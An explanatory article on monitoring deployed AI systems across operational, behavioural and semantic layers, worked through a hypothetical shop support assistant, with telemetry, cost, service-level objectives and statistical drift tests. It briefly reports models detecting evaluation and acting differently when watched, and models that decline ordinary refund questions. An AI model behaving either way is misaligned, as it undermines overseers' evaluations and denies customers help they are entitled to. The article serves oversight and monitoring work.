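# Monitoring AI Systems in Layers: Operational Health, Behaviour and Semantic Correctness

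## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it repeatedly while people use it, to find out whether it still works as it should. A system that worked well at release can get worse later because a server fails, a supplier changes a component, or the world changes and answers that used to be right become wrong.

For decades, operators have monitored ordinary software mainly by watching for crashes, delays and error messages. AI systems need the same checks, but they can also go wrong while every machine runs normally. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, a study based on focus groups with 37 practitioners, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write that machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data, fail "not with crashes, but through wrong decisions". Engineers call a failure that raises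 no technical error a silent failure.

### The system around the model

A model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. A large language model is fitted to very large amounts of text and produces more text when given some. An AI system is the model together with the data, prompts, tools, servers and application that make it useful. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, makes the same distinction but also includes the people and procedures that run the system as part of it.

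In a hypothetical example, a shop's support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. When a customer types a question, the application adds it to a prompt, which is the text the model receives, alongside standing instructions about tone and what the assistant may promise. The model must then give an answer about the shop's rules and perhaps the customer's order, but its training is not a reliable source for either.

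The assistant gets the shop's rules through retrieval. Before launch, software copies the shop's policy pages, cuts them into passages and stores the passages in a search index. When a customer asks a question, the system searches the index for the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the shop edits a policy page, the assistant keeps using the old text until a person or a scheduled job rebuilds the index. An answer can be wrong because the search returned an unsuitable or outdated passage, or because the model misstated a good one. That is why Naveed and colleagues treat the quality of retrieval and the quality of the generated text as separate things to measure.

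The model cannot open the shop's database, so it gets the order through a tool call. It produces a short structured request that names a tool and gives it arguments, here the order-lookup tool and an order number. The application runs the lookup and adds the result, including the delivery date, to the prompt. The model then uses it to write its answer.

An agent is an AI system in which this cycle can repeat many times. The model's output selects the next step, the application carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the model produces a final answer. Some agents also make plans and store notes in memory between steps. The support assistant is a simple case, with a search and perhaps one lookup per question. Longer chains require more monitoring because a final answer can look fine even if the agent repeated steps without making progress or, as Naveed and colleagues point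 out, reached the answer through an unsafe action.

### Evaluation, monitoring and observability

Before releasing a system, developers evaluate it by giving it a chosen set of inputs, often with known right answers, and scoring its outputs. Monitoring starts when the system goes into use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word for any type of measurement made once a system is in "at least partial working operation". A trial on a tenth of the shop's customers would already count. Naveed and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for collecting and analysing data from the running system to determine whether it continues to operate as expected. The narrower sense is more useful here because the operator has to say what was expected.

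An AI system still needs monitoring after a good evaluation, and Rao and colleagues give several reasons. Most evaluations take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. AI systems typically give varying outputs for the same input, so a question answered correctly once may get a different answer the next time. Researchers have also found some models detecting that they were being evaluated, so those models may act differently in ordinary use. A simpler reason applies to the support assistant, since an evaluation in March cannot test a returns policy that the shop adopts in June. Evaluation methods can also be used for monitoring, as when the shop's engineers put the March test questions to the live assistant every night.

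Observability is a property of the system, whereas monitoring is something people do. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies software for collecting operating data, defines observability as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs. These outputs are mostly telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. If replies that used to take two seconds suddenly take nine, monitoring reveals the delay. If the system is observable enough, an engineer can then trace the delay to the order database without first adding new measuring code. A team can have one without much of the other. For example, a script that checks every minute whether the chat window loads is monitoring with almost no observability, while a store of detailed records that nobody looks at provides observability with almost no monitoring.

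OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives the standard definitions of the three main forms of telemetry. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests in the past five minutes that ended in an error. A log is a timestamped message that a component writes when something happens ("order lookup failed, 14:02:07"). A trace records the path of a single request through the components that handled it. It consists of spans, one for each operation, each with a name, timings and further details.

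For a customer who asks where a parcel is, the assistant's trace would contain one span for the whole request and, beneath it, spans for the policy search, the first model call, the order lookup and the second model call, which writes the reply. The people who set up the tracing choose what the spans store. The sample span in OpenTelemetry's primer holds items such as the request type, web address and status code, which are enough to find a slow or broken component but don't help in judging whether a reply was true. To judge that, someone must have decided beforehand to keep the customer's question, the retrieved passages and the reply, which takes up storage and puts private conversations on file.

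### Baselines, thresholds, ground truth and proxies

To interpret a system's present behaviour, an operator needs a baseline, meaning a past period or reference data to compare it with. For example, if 45% of the support assistant's conversations today use the order-lookup tool, that figure is neither good nor bad in itself. If the share had stayed near 30% for months, something has changed, though it may only be that a courier is on strike and more customers are asking about late parcels.

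A threshold is the value at which a reading triggers a response, usually an alert to an engineer. The shop might set an alert for any day when the share of lookups falls below 25% or rises above 35%. Narrower limits catch smaller changes but raise more false alarms. The shop has to judge where to set the limits, based on how much harm a missed fault would do and how much of its engineers' time it is willing to spend on false alarms.

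Checking whether an answer is correct requires ground truth, meaning the right answer or the actual outcome, which baselines and thresholds don't provide. Its availability varies widely between tasks, as the notes for a Stanford course, *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), illustrate. When Google Maps predicts an arrival time, the end of the trip reveals the true one. A bank that screens payments for fraud may wait one to three months, because customers have that long to dispute a transaction. A translation service gets no right answer unless somebody supplies a better translation. The support assistant falls in between, because the shop's written policy and order database usually contain a right answer, but someone still has to compare the assistant's words with it.

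Where ground truth is late or expensive, operators fall back on a proxy, a quantity they measure in place of the one that matters. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, gives the example of user happiness. Nobody can measure it directly, but happy users stay on a site longer, so engineers measure the time they spend there. The shop could count how many customers click a thumbs-down button or ask for a human. Such counts are useful as long as they track what they replace, but they can fail to, since a customer who gets a wrong answer in a friendly tone may well click thumbs-up.

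In six of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, the teams recorded statistics about what their models predicted. Teams in four of the groups recorded outcomes, such as the share of visitors who went on to buy. Seven sessions at six organisations are too few for an industry-wide estimate, but the difference is unsurprising because a prediction is available at once, while an outcome often arrives late or not at all.

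### Three layers

These distinctions divide monitoring into three kinds of measurement. The first requires only data that the system records about how its own hardware and software are running. The second requires a record of what the system produced or did, and a baseline to compare it with. The third is the most demanding because a person or program must interpret an output and compare its meaning with a reference.

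| Layer | Question | Evidence it needs | A typical measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Is the system running? | Telemetry from servers and software | Share of requests that end in a technical error |
| Behavioural | Is the system acting as expected? | Records of outputs and actions, plus a baseline | Share of conversations that use a given tool |
| Semantic | Are the outputs correct? | The content of outputs, plus known answers, source documents or expert judgement | Share of sampled answers that are wrong |

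Monitoring tends to become more expensive and difficult from the top row to the bottom, and a good reading in one row does not guarantee a good reading in another.

*Detection, Response, and the Illusion of Control*, a chapter of an online book on AI security, describes the same layers with nearly the same three questions, and adds a fourth, contextual layer for attempts to manipulate the system. Munib Shah wrote the book. Its *About the Author* page describes him as a security architect but leaves his years of experience and contact details blank. The chapter presents a practitioner's useful scheme and does not claim that the layers came from an experiment. It opens with a story about a clinical system whose corrupted data went unnoticed for months. The story cites no source, and the book's *Preface* explains that its scenarios are hypothetical, so the story is not evidence.

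The chapter is also slightly imprecise about where the second layer ends. Its behavioural measurements include whether a model's confidence scores match its actual correctness, but checking this requires knowing which answers were right. It would be clearer to put every measurement of correctness in the semantic layer and keep the behavioural layer for patterns that an operator can count without judging correctness.

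These ideas are older than the chapter and have no single author. The 2022 course notes separated operational expectations from expectations about a model's performance. In their example, an English–French translation system is operationally expected to return a translation within a second, and its performance expectation is that 99% of translations are accurate. The system violates the first expectation if it returns nothing and the second if it keeps returning bad French. The distinction also applies outside AI. OpenTelemetry's primer describes an ordinary web shop that is up 100% of the time but is still unreliable, because clicking on a pair of black shoes does not always put black shoes in the cart.

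The vocabulary of monitoring has not settled. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on checking autonomous systems while they run, uses "semantic monitoring" to mean enforcing a particular field's rules about safety and the order of events, which overlaps with correctness but is not the same. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, divides the subject into five layers, from the model's internal activity down to the graphics chips. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues still describe the field's common terminology as nascent.

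### The support assistant and its stale policy

On a normal day, 30,000 of the support assistant's 100,000 conversations use the order-lookup tool. The assistant gives a wrong answer in 2% of conversations, or 2,000 a day, for unrelated reasons such as misreading a question or muddling a delivery rule.

The shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14. An employee updates the policy page on the website, but nobody rebuilds the search index. When a customer asks the assistant how long they have to return a pair of boots, the search finds the returns passage as usual, with the old 30-day limit. The model repeats the figure accurately and politely. A customer who trusts the answer and sends the boots back on day 20 is six days too late.

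Users ask about the returns window in about 5% of conversations, or 5,000 a day, and the system now gives the wrong answer in all of them. If the usual 2,000 errors all fall in other conversations, the daily total rises to 7,000 and the error rate from 2% to 7%.

The example is invented, but the type of fault is familiar. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a classification of how AI systems fail in use, lists the stale retrieval index as its own category and describes such failures as "frequently silent for weeks". Zinkevich warned of the same thing in simpler systems, long before language models were connected to search indexes. Google Play once relied on a data table that had not been updated for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. Zinkevich describes a slow decay as data goes out of date, whereas the shop's assistant becomes wrong about returns as soon as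 the new policy takes effect.

The example assumes the 2% and 7% figures. No screen at the shop displays either number, and its engineers could estimate them only by sampling conversations and checking the answers against the policy in force.

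## Operational monitoring: is the system running?

The shop's existing screens probably show how long each request took, whether it finished, how much computing it used and whether any component reported a technical error. Software can collect these operational measurements without reading the replies, which makes this layer inexpensive to run but unable to detect wrong answers.

### Latency, traffic, errors and saturation

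Most operational monitoring methods come from site reliability engineering, which Google developed to keep large online services running. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on the subject, recommends measuring latency, traffic, errors and saturation if a team can measure only four things.

Latency is the time it takes to serve a request. The average is a poor summary because it can hide slow requests. In Google's example, a service has an average latency of 100 milliseconds, but 1% of requests may still take 5 seconds each. This can happen if the other 99% take about 50 milliseconds each. Engineers therefore use percentiles. The 99th percentile, or p99, is the time within which 99% of requests finish. The 50th percentile is the median, which describes a typical request.

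Rare delays affect more requests when a system takes several steps to answer. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being slow, a request with n steps has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one slow step. That chance is about 4% for a parcel question to the support assistant, which takes four steps, and 50% for an agent that takes 69 steps.

Percentiles are also hard to combine, because the p99 for a day is not the average of its 24 hourly p99s. Google recommends storing counts of requests in each response-time band, such as 10 to 30 milliseconds. Engineers can add these counts across hours and servers before calculating a percentile.

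Traffic is the demand on the system. The support assistant's 100,000 conversations a day average about 1.2 a second, though evenings will be busier. Google generally avoids monitoring software that learns its own thresholds, but makes an exception for rules that detect unexpected changes in traffic. Saturation is how full the system is. Many services slow down well before they reach full capacity, so a rise in p99 latency over a minute or so can give early warning.

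Google's definition of an error includes explicit failures, responses slower than the operator promised, and responses that report success but contain the wrong content. The last kind falls outside the operational layer because finding it requires examining the content, and Google notes that only end-to-end tests detect it. *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of Google's handbook, recommends tracking correctness in every system but adds that ensuring it is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility.

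### One request, step by step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. The model produces its reply one token at a time, so a long answer takes longer than a short one even when nothing is wrong.

With invented figures, the support assistant's trace for a parcel question might look like this.

| Span | Starts at | Takes | Other data |
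|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 0.0 s | 4.0 s | Success |
| Policy search | 0.0 s | 0.2 s | Success, four passages |
| First model call | 0.2 s | 0.9 s | 2,000 tokens in (1,200 cached), 30 out; ended with a tool request |
| Order lookup | 1.1 s | 0.3 s | Success |
| Second model call | 1.4 s | 2.6 s | 2,200 tokens in (1,200 cached), 101 out; first token after 0.6 s; ended normally |

All five spans have the same trace identifier, and each of the last four has the first as its parent, so software can reassemble them into a tree. The tree gets deeper when one agent hands work to another. *AI agent observability*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Sentry, gives an example in which the second agent's model and tool calls sit beneath the step that handed over the work.

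The time to first token is 0.6 seconds for the second model call, but the customer has already waited 1.4 seconds when that call starts, so the first word appears after 2.0 seconds. The shop should therefore also measure the wait from the moment the question arrives. The software developer Holloran (2026) argues in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that users feel the wait for the first piece of text, which total duration hides.

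After the first token, the useful measure is the time per output token:

time per output token = (total time − time to first token) ÷ (output tokens − 1)

If a call takes 2.6 seconds to return 101 tokens, and the first token arrives after 0.6 seconds, each later token takes (2.6 − 0.6) ÷ 100 seconds, or 20 milliseconds. The same call might take 4.6 seconds the next day. If the reply has 201 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the model has started to write longer answers. If it still has 101 tokens but each takes 40 milliseconds, the model is running more slowly, perhaps because the supplier's servers are overloaded. The total time is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the token count and the time per token separately.

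The cached tokens in the table are the assistant's standing instructions, which are identical for every customer. The supplier keeps them in processed form and charges less for reusing them. The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens that come from the cache, here 2,400 of 4,200, or 57%. Holloran's method for calculating cost amounts to this:

cost = (input − cached input) × full price + cached input × reduced price + output × output price

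At invented prices of 2 dollars, 20 cents and 10 dollars per million tokens, the request costs 0.54 cents. If an engineer adds the current time to the first line of the prompt, the cache hit rate falls to zero, because caches typically require the beginning of a prompt to match exactly. The cost then rises to 0.97 cents, an increase of 80% for the same answer.

Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's excludes them. An engineer who copied Anthropic's figure directly would record 1,800 input tokens for this request instead of 4,200. Sentry warns against the opposite mistake of adding cached tokens to a total that already includes them.

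Cost can also reveal a technical fault. In an August 2026 account published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, engineers who run agents write that a sudden rise in cost almost always indicates a bug, such as an agent calling the same tool over and over. They recommend an alert when one session costs several times the recent average. They also recommend hard limits on repeated steps, because a fast loop can use up its budget before anyone reads the alert.

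Their claim that such a loop burns tokens "geometrically" is a little too strong for the usual case. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 200 to the next one, ten model calls use 29,000 input tokens in total and fifty use 345,000. Five times as many calls use about twelve times as many tokens, so growth is closer to the square of the number of steps, which is still fast enough to make cost a sensitive alarm.

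### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Monitoring tools can compare traces from different models only if the fields have agreed names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* proposes such names. For each model call, it requires the type of operation and the supplier, and an error type if the call failed. It recommends recording token counts, the model that actually answered and the reason the model stopped. The stop reason is useful because the value "length" shows that a reply hit its token limit and may break off mid-sentence, so software can count such replies without reading them.

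The conventions are unfinished, although OpenTelemetry as a whole is mature. In May, CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) described the project as ready for widespread production use. But the specification for model calls and most of its fields have the status "Development". A few general fields, such as the error type, are stable. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* says the project has moved this work to a separate repository and stopped maintaining the old pages. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release as of August 21. On December 4, Holloran reported that everything in the new repository was still in development.

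The older specification calls the count of tokens written to a cache `cache_creation`, while Holloran, working from the newer repository, calls it `cache_write`. A chart that uses the old name may go blank after an upgrade even though the system is fine. Holloran advises keeping the tracing software at a fixed version and avoiding dashboards whose field names would be hard to change.

Maintaining the software that produces these traces also takes a lot of work, because every framework for building AI applications works differently. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents inspect a framework, write the tracing code and check the resulting telemetry against the conventions, while engineers review the plan and the code.

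### A service-level objective of 99.9%

An operator needs to decide how much failure is acceptable. Google's handbook calls the measured quantity a service-level indicator and the target for it a service-level objective. A service-level agreement is a contract that sets consequences for missing the target. Google considers a 100% target unrealistic and undesirable, so a team allows itself an error budget, the amount of failure the objective permits.

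Suppose the shop wants the support assistant to be available 99.9% of the time over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the target allows 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes, of outage. The shop could instead count requests. If each conversation counts as one request, the assistant serves 3 million requests in 30 days, of which 3,000 can fail. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that Google measures its own services by requests because a worldwide service is nearly always working for some users.

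The two budgets are equivalent only when traffic during an outage is average. If the assistant goes down for 43.2 minutes when traffic is three times the average, the outage is just within the time budget, but about 9,000 requests fail, which is three times the request budget.

The stale returns policy doesn't count against either budget, because its 5,000 wrong answers a day all arrive promptly and without a technical error. If the shop could count them as failures, they would use up the month's allowance in a little over 14 hours, and the success rate would be 95% instead of the 99.9% or better shown on the operational dashboard.

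### What a success status certifies

A web server normally reports success with the status code 200. Tyk's *Why 200 response codes are not always okay* notes that the standard for web requests defines this code as meaning that the request has succeeded. For the support assistant, the code shows that a server received the request, recognised and reported no error, and began to send a response.

An HTTP 200 status may not mean that the response was complete. A server sends the status before the content, so if the assistant displays its reply word by word and the model call fails partway through, the server has already sent the 200. An application can also catch an internal failure and return "Sorry, something went wrong" with the same code.

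A success status does not mean that the content is true, that the model chose the right tool or that the retrieved information is current. Sentry describes a chat request that returns 200 in 4.2 seconds although the agent picked the wrong tool, received outdated information and summarised it accurately. The spans inside a trace have the same limitation. If the policy search succeeds, the index has returned some passages, but they may not be the current rules. A status recorded on the server also does not prove that the customer's browser displayed the reply.

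The shop could still detect the stale policy from operational data. Naveed and colleagues list freshness among the properties to monitor in the data that feeds a model. The shop could compare the time of the last edit to a policy page with the time of the last index rebuild, and raise an alert if the edit is newer. This check requires two timestamps, and nobody has to read the replies. But someone has to anticipate the fault, and the check would pass if a scheduled job rebuilt the index from an old copy of the page.

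### Fast alarms and the layers above

Operational monitoring works best for detecting outright failures, because software can time and count every request with little overhead. The results are also fairly unambiguous, since whether a request timed out doesn't depend on how one interprets what the customer asked.

Engineers turn the error budget into an alarm by calculating a burn rate, which is the observed failure rate divided by the permitted one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, a manual for another commercial monitoring product, gives a threshold of 14.4 over one hour for a 99.9% objective. That rate uses 2% of the month's budget in an hour, because 2% of the 720 hours in 30 days is 14.4. For the support assistant, the threshold is 60 failures among the roughly 4,200 requests in an average hour. The alarm also checks the latest five minutes,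 so that it stops soon after the fault does. In a total outage at average traffic, the sixtieth failure would come after about 52 seconds.

An alarm also needs someone willing to respond to it. The slowest 5% of requests to Bigtable, a large storage service at Google, once triggered so many alerts that the team running it often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its latency target and turned off email alerts, which gave engineers time to fix the underlying causes.

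Analysts need operational data to interpret behavioural and semantic data. Suppose the order database slows down and 10,000 of the day's 30,000 order conversations time out. Those customers receive no reply to grade, so the share of wrong answers among the other 90,000 conversations can stay at 2%. If the failed conversations also drop out of the records, the share that use the order-lookup tool appears to fall from 30% to 22%. That is below the shop's alert threshold of 25%, and an analyst who doesn't know about the timeouts might conclude that customers have started asking different questions.

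The same telemetry also supplies much of the data for those layers, and it can be missing even when the service is working. The engineers in CNCF's account send traces in the background so that a broken trace store never delays a customer, and they accept losing some records when it breaks. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave a larger gap. Recording the text of prompts and replies is optional, and Holloran notes that it is off by default. If the shop installs tracing and keeps the defaults, it can count every tool call but will have no replies to check.

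## Behavioural monitoring: is the system acting as expected?

The shop can go beyond operational monitoring by counting the support assistant's tool calls, even if it stores no replies. If the share of conversations that include an order lookup jumps from 30% to 80% overnight, the assistant's behaviour has changed, even if every lookup succeeds.

Behaviour here means how often a system produces each kind of output or action across many requests. Behavioural monitoring compares these frequencies with a baseline and does not judge whether any particular output was right. A single conversation is not enough to measure behaviour in this sense, just as one toss can't show that a coin is biased.

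### What to count

Five measurements cover most of what the support assistant does. Each can rise for a harmless reason or because of a fault.

| Measurement | How software obtains it | A harmless cause of a rise | A fault with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A phrase list or small classifier marks replies that decline to help | More customers ask for legal advice | A new model version declines ordinary refund questions |
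| Answer length | Count of words or tokens | Customers ask harder questions | A prompt edit makes replies ramble |
| Language mix | A language detector labels each reply | The shop opens in Spain | Customers who write in English get replies in Spanish |
| Tool choice | Tool names in the trace | A courier goes on strike | The model looks up orders when customers ask about opening hours |
| Step count | Number of model and tool calls in the trace | More customers ask about several orders at once | The model repeats a failed search |

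Averages can hide changes in answer length and step count. An average of 80 words per reply could mean that most replies have about 80 words, or that half are one line long and half are much longer. The shop should therefore record how many values fall in each band, as Google recommends for response times. For step counts, the extreme values matter most, because an agent stuck in a loop may produce a few traces with 50 steps while the median stays at four.

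Refusal and language detectors process the text of a reply, but they are still behavioural because they don't test whether a refusal was justified or whether a reply's Spanish was accurate. Checks of whether answers agree with one another, or whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, belong to the semantic layer.

### Input drift, output drift and concept drift

Drift is a change over time, and it helps to say what has changed. Let X stand for the inputs, Ŷ for the system's outputs and Y for the right answers. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, define three types:

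- Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs.
- Output drift is a change in P(Ŷ), the distribution of outputs.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between an input and its right answer.

Input drift often causes output drift without any change in the system. Suppose parcel questions make up 25% of the shop's conversations, and the assistant uses the lookup tool in 96% of those and 8% of the rest, or 30% overall. If parcel questions rise to 40% of conversations before Christmas, overall tool use climbs to 43%, although the assistant handles each type of question as before. The shop can discover this by calculating tool use separately for each type. The nightly test questions also help, because they hold the inputs constant.

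Software can detect input and output drift from records alone. Concept drift is a change in the right answers, so confirming it requires ground truth. In the stale returns policy example, the question stayed the same but the right answer went from 30 days to 14. Leest and colleagues point out that input and output drift may be benign, whereas concept drift usually makes a model perform worse. Behavioural monitoring therefore cannot confirm the most harmful type of drift, though it can sometimes provide a hint. *Why AI Quality Monitors Conflate Model Drift, Data Drift, and Prompt Drift*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, suggests watching how often users rephrase their questions.

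### Two tests of one rise in tool use

Suppose the lookup tool appears in 30% of 2,000 baseline conversations and 33% of 2,000 recent ones. A z-test compares the difference with the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p̄ (1 − p̄) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of conversations, and p̄ is the share in both samples combined, which is 31.5%. The denominator is 0.0147, so z is 0.03 ÷ 0.0147, or about 2.04. If nothing had changed, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time. An alarm set at the 5% level therefore goes off.

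The population stability index, or PSI, measures the size of a shift. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring lenders' risk models, lists stability indices among the usual checks in that field. The formula is:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum runs over the categories, with pᵢ the present share of category i and qᵢ its baseline share. There are two categories in this case, conversations with a lookup and conversations without one:

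(0.33 − 0.30) ln(0.33/0.30) + (0.67 − 0.70) ln(0.67/0.70) ≈ 0.004

A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, so this alarm does not go off. For a rise from 30% to 80%, the index is about 1.12 and both alarms go off.

The tests give different results for the smaller rise because z depends on the amount of data and the index doesn't. When both samples contain n conversations and the change is small, z² is approximately n × PSI ÷ 2. With 2,000 conversations in each sample, z² is about 1,000 × 0.00417, or 4.17, so z is about 2.04. With a full day's 100,000 conversations in each sample, z for the same rise would be 14.4 and the index would still be 0.004. At that volume, even a rise from 30% to 30.5% is statistically significant. The z-test can show that a change is probably real, but the shop still has to judge whether it is large enough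 to matter.

The rule of thumb for the index is also too lax for this purpose. Tool use would have to rise from 30% to just over 45% before the index reached 0.1. At the shop's own alert limit of 35%, the index is only about 0.011.

Small samples cause the opposite problem, because chance alone pushes the index above zero. With ten categories and 200 conversations in each sample, it averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. This matters if a team follows tianpan.co's advice to calculate the index over one hour as well as over 7 and 30 days. The shop handles about 4,200 conversations an hour, which is plenty, but the Spanish ones alone might be too few.

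### False alarms from many metrics

A daily test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on average one day in 20. If the shop tests 20 independent metrics every day and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real metrics are related (longer answers also use more tokens), so false alarms tend to fall on the same days and the chance is below 64%. The average is still one false alarm a day.

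The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it when comparing many features of a model's text at once. With 20 metrics, each test uses a 0.25% level, and the daily chance of a false alarm falls back to about 5%. But the shop repeats the tests every day, and over 30 days the chance of at least one false alarm is 78%.

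More frequent checks make this worse. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping at a striking result therefore invalidates the test. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring graded model outputs, a z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test did so on 3%.

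Sequential tests remain valid however often someone checks the results. One such test measures evidence by the money of an imaginary bettor, who starts with 1 dollar and bets that tool use has risen from 30% to 33%. After each conversation, the bettor's money is multiplied by 0.33/0.30, or 1.1, if the assistant used the lookup tool, and by 0.67/0.70, or about 0.957, if it didn't. If the true share is still 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.957 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the bettor ever reaches 20 dollars to 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check after every conversation and raise an alarm at 20 dollars, with at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

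The method can also detect a change quickly. If the share has risen to 33%, the bettor reaches 20 dollars after roughly 1,400 conversations, or about 20 minutes of average traffic. If it has risen to 80%, about 45 conversations are enough. For 20 metrics, the shop can run 20 bets and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20 dollars. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* notes that averaging requires no further correction, even if the metrics are related.

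In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used a small neural network to set the bets and added a tolerance so that the test does not flag changes below a chosen size. In one experiment, they retrained three models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each and compared how toxic the outputs were. With up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

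All of this depends on an accurate description of normal behaviour. If customers ask more parcel questions every evening, a fixed share of 30% is wrong at that time, and the bettor's winnings on ordinary traffic can raise a false alarm. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found this kind of failure in real forecasting data, where sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends counting a detector's alarms on data known to be clean before relying on its guarantee.

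### Comparing texts

A system either uses a tool or doesn't, but its replies can vary in many ways. The simplest way to compare replies is to reduce each one to a number, such as its word count. Dima and colleagues then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of last month's replies had at most 80 words but only 52% of today's do, the gap at that point is 8 percentage points. With 2,000 replies from each period, any gap above about 4.3 points is significant at the 5% level. Such simple features were enough to distinguish several models, although most were old OpenAI models.

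Word counts don't measure topic or tone, so engineers use embeddings for these. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The shop could average the embeddings of the support assistant's replies from last month, do the same for today's, and measure the distance between the two averages. But if half the replies became more curt and half more effusive, the two shifts could cancel out.

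Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect such changes because it compares individual replies in pairs. It requires a kernel, a function k that gives a high value to similar texts and a low value to different ones. For groups A and B, the squared discrepancy is:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

If the groups come from the same distribution, replies are as similar across groups as within them, so the result is close to zero. As a simple example, suppose the kernel k is 1 if two conversations both use the lookup tool or neither does, and 0 otherwise. If the share of conversations using the tool rises from 30% in A to 80% in B, the average of k is 0.58 within A, 0.68 within B and 0.38 between them, so the result is 0.58 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.5. If the share rises only to 33%, the result is 0.0018. With embeddings, the kernel usually falls smoothly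 from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two texts grows.

A permutation test checks whether the discrepancy between the two groups is larger than chance would produce. It mixes the groups, splits them at random and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the real discrepancy is significant at the 5% level.

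The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. This kernel is sensitive to small changes in wording, whether or not they change the meaning. An embedding kernel is more sensitive to topic, but two replies that differ only in that one says "14 days" and the other "30 days" will usually get similar embeddings.

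### Detecting a changed model behind an API

The support assistant's model probably runs on a supplier's servers, and the shop reaches it through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text. The supplier can replace the model, compress it to save money or change the software around it without telling anyone. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a supplier offers a model) and found that 11 gave different output distributions from the Llama models they were supposed to be running.

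*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper check, which sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests a single token. Along with the token, some APIs return the log probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and applies a permutation test.

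The researchers tested their method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five open models. They scored each method by how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for an MMD test. Its lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it is clearly cheaper. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents, compared with 332 dollars for the algebra questions and 146 dollars for MMD.

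They then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none with a confirmed cause. Two suppliers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The method works only with APIs that return probabilities. On the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They set the model to always choose the most likely token and searched for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. The reply to such a prompt varies between requests, but a tiny change in the model breaks the tie and the variation stops. The team sampled up to five such prompts 50 times each on 53 endpoints and then three times a day for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the supplier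 Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model.

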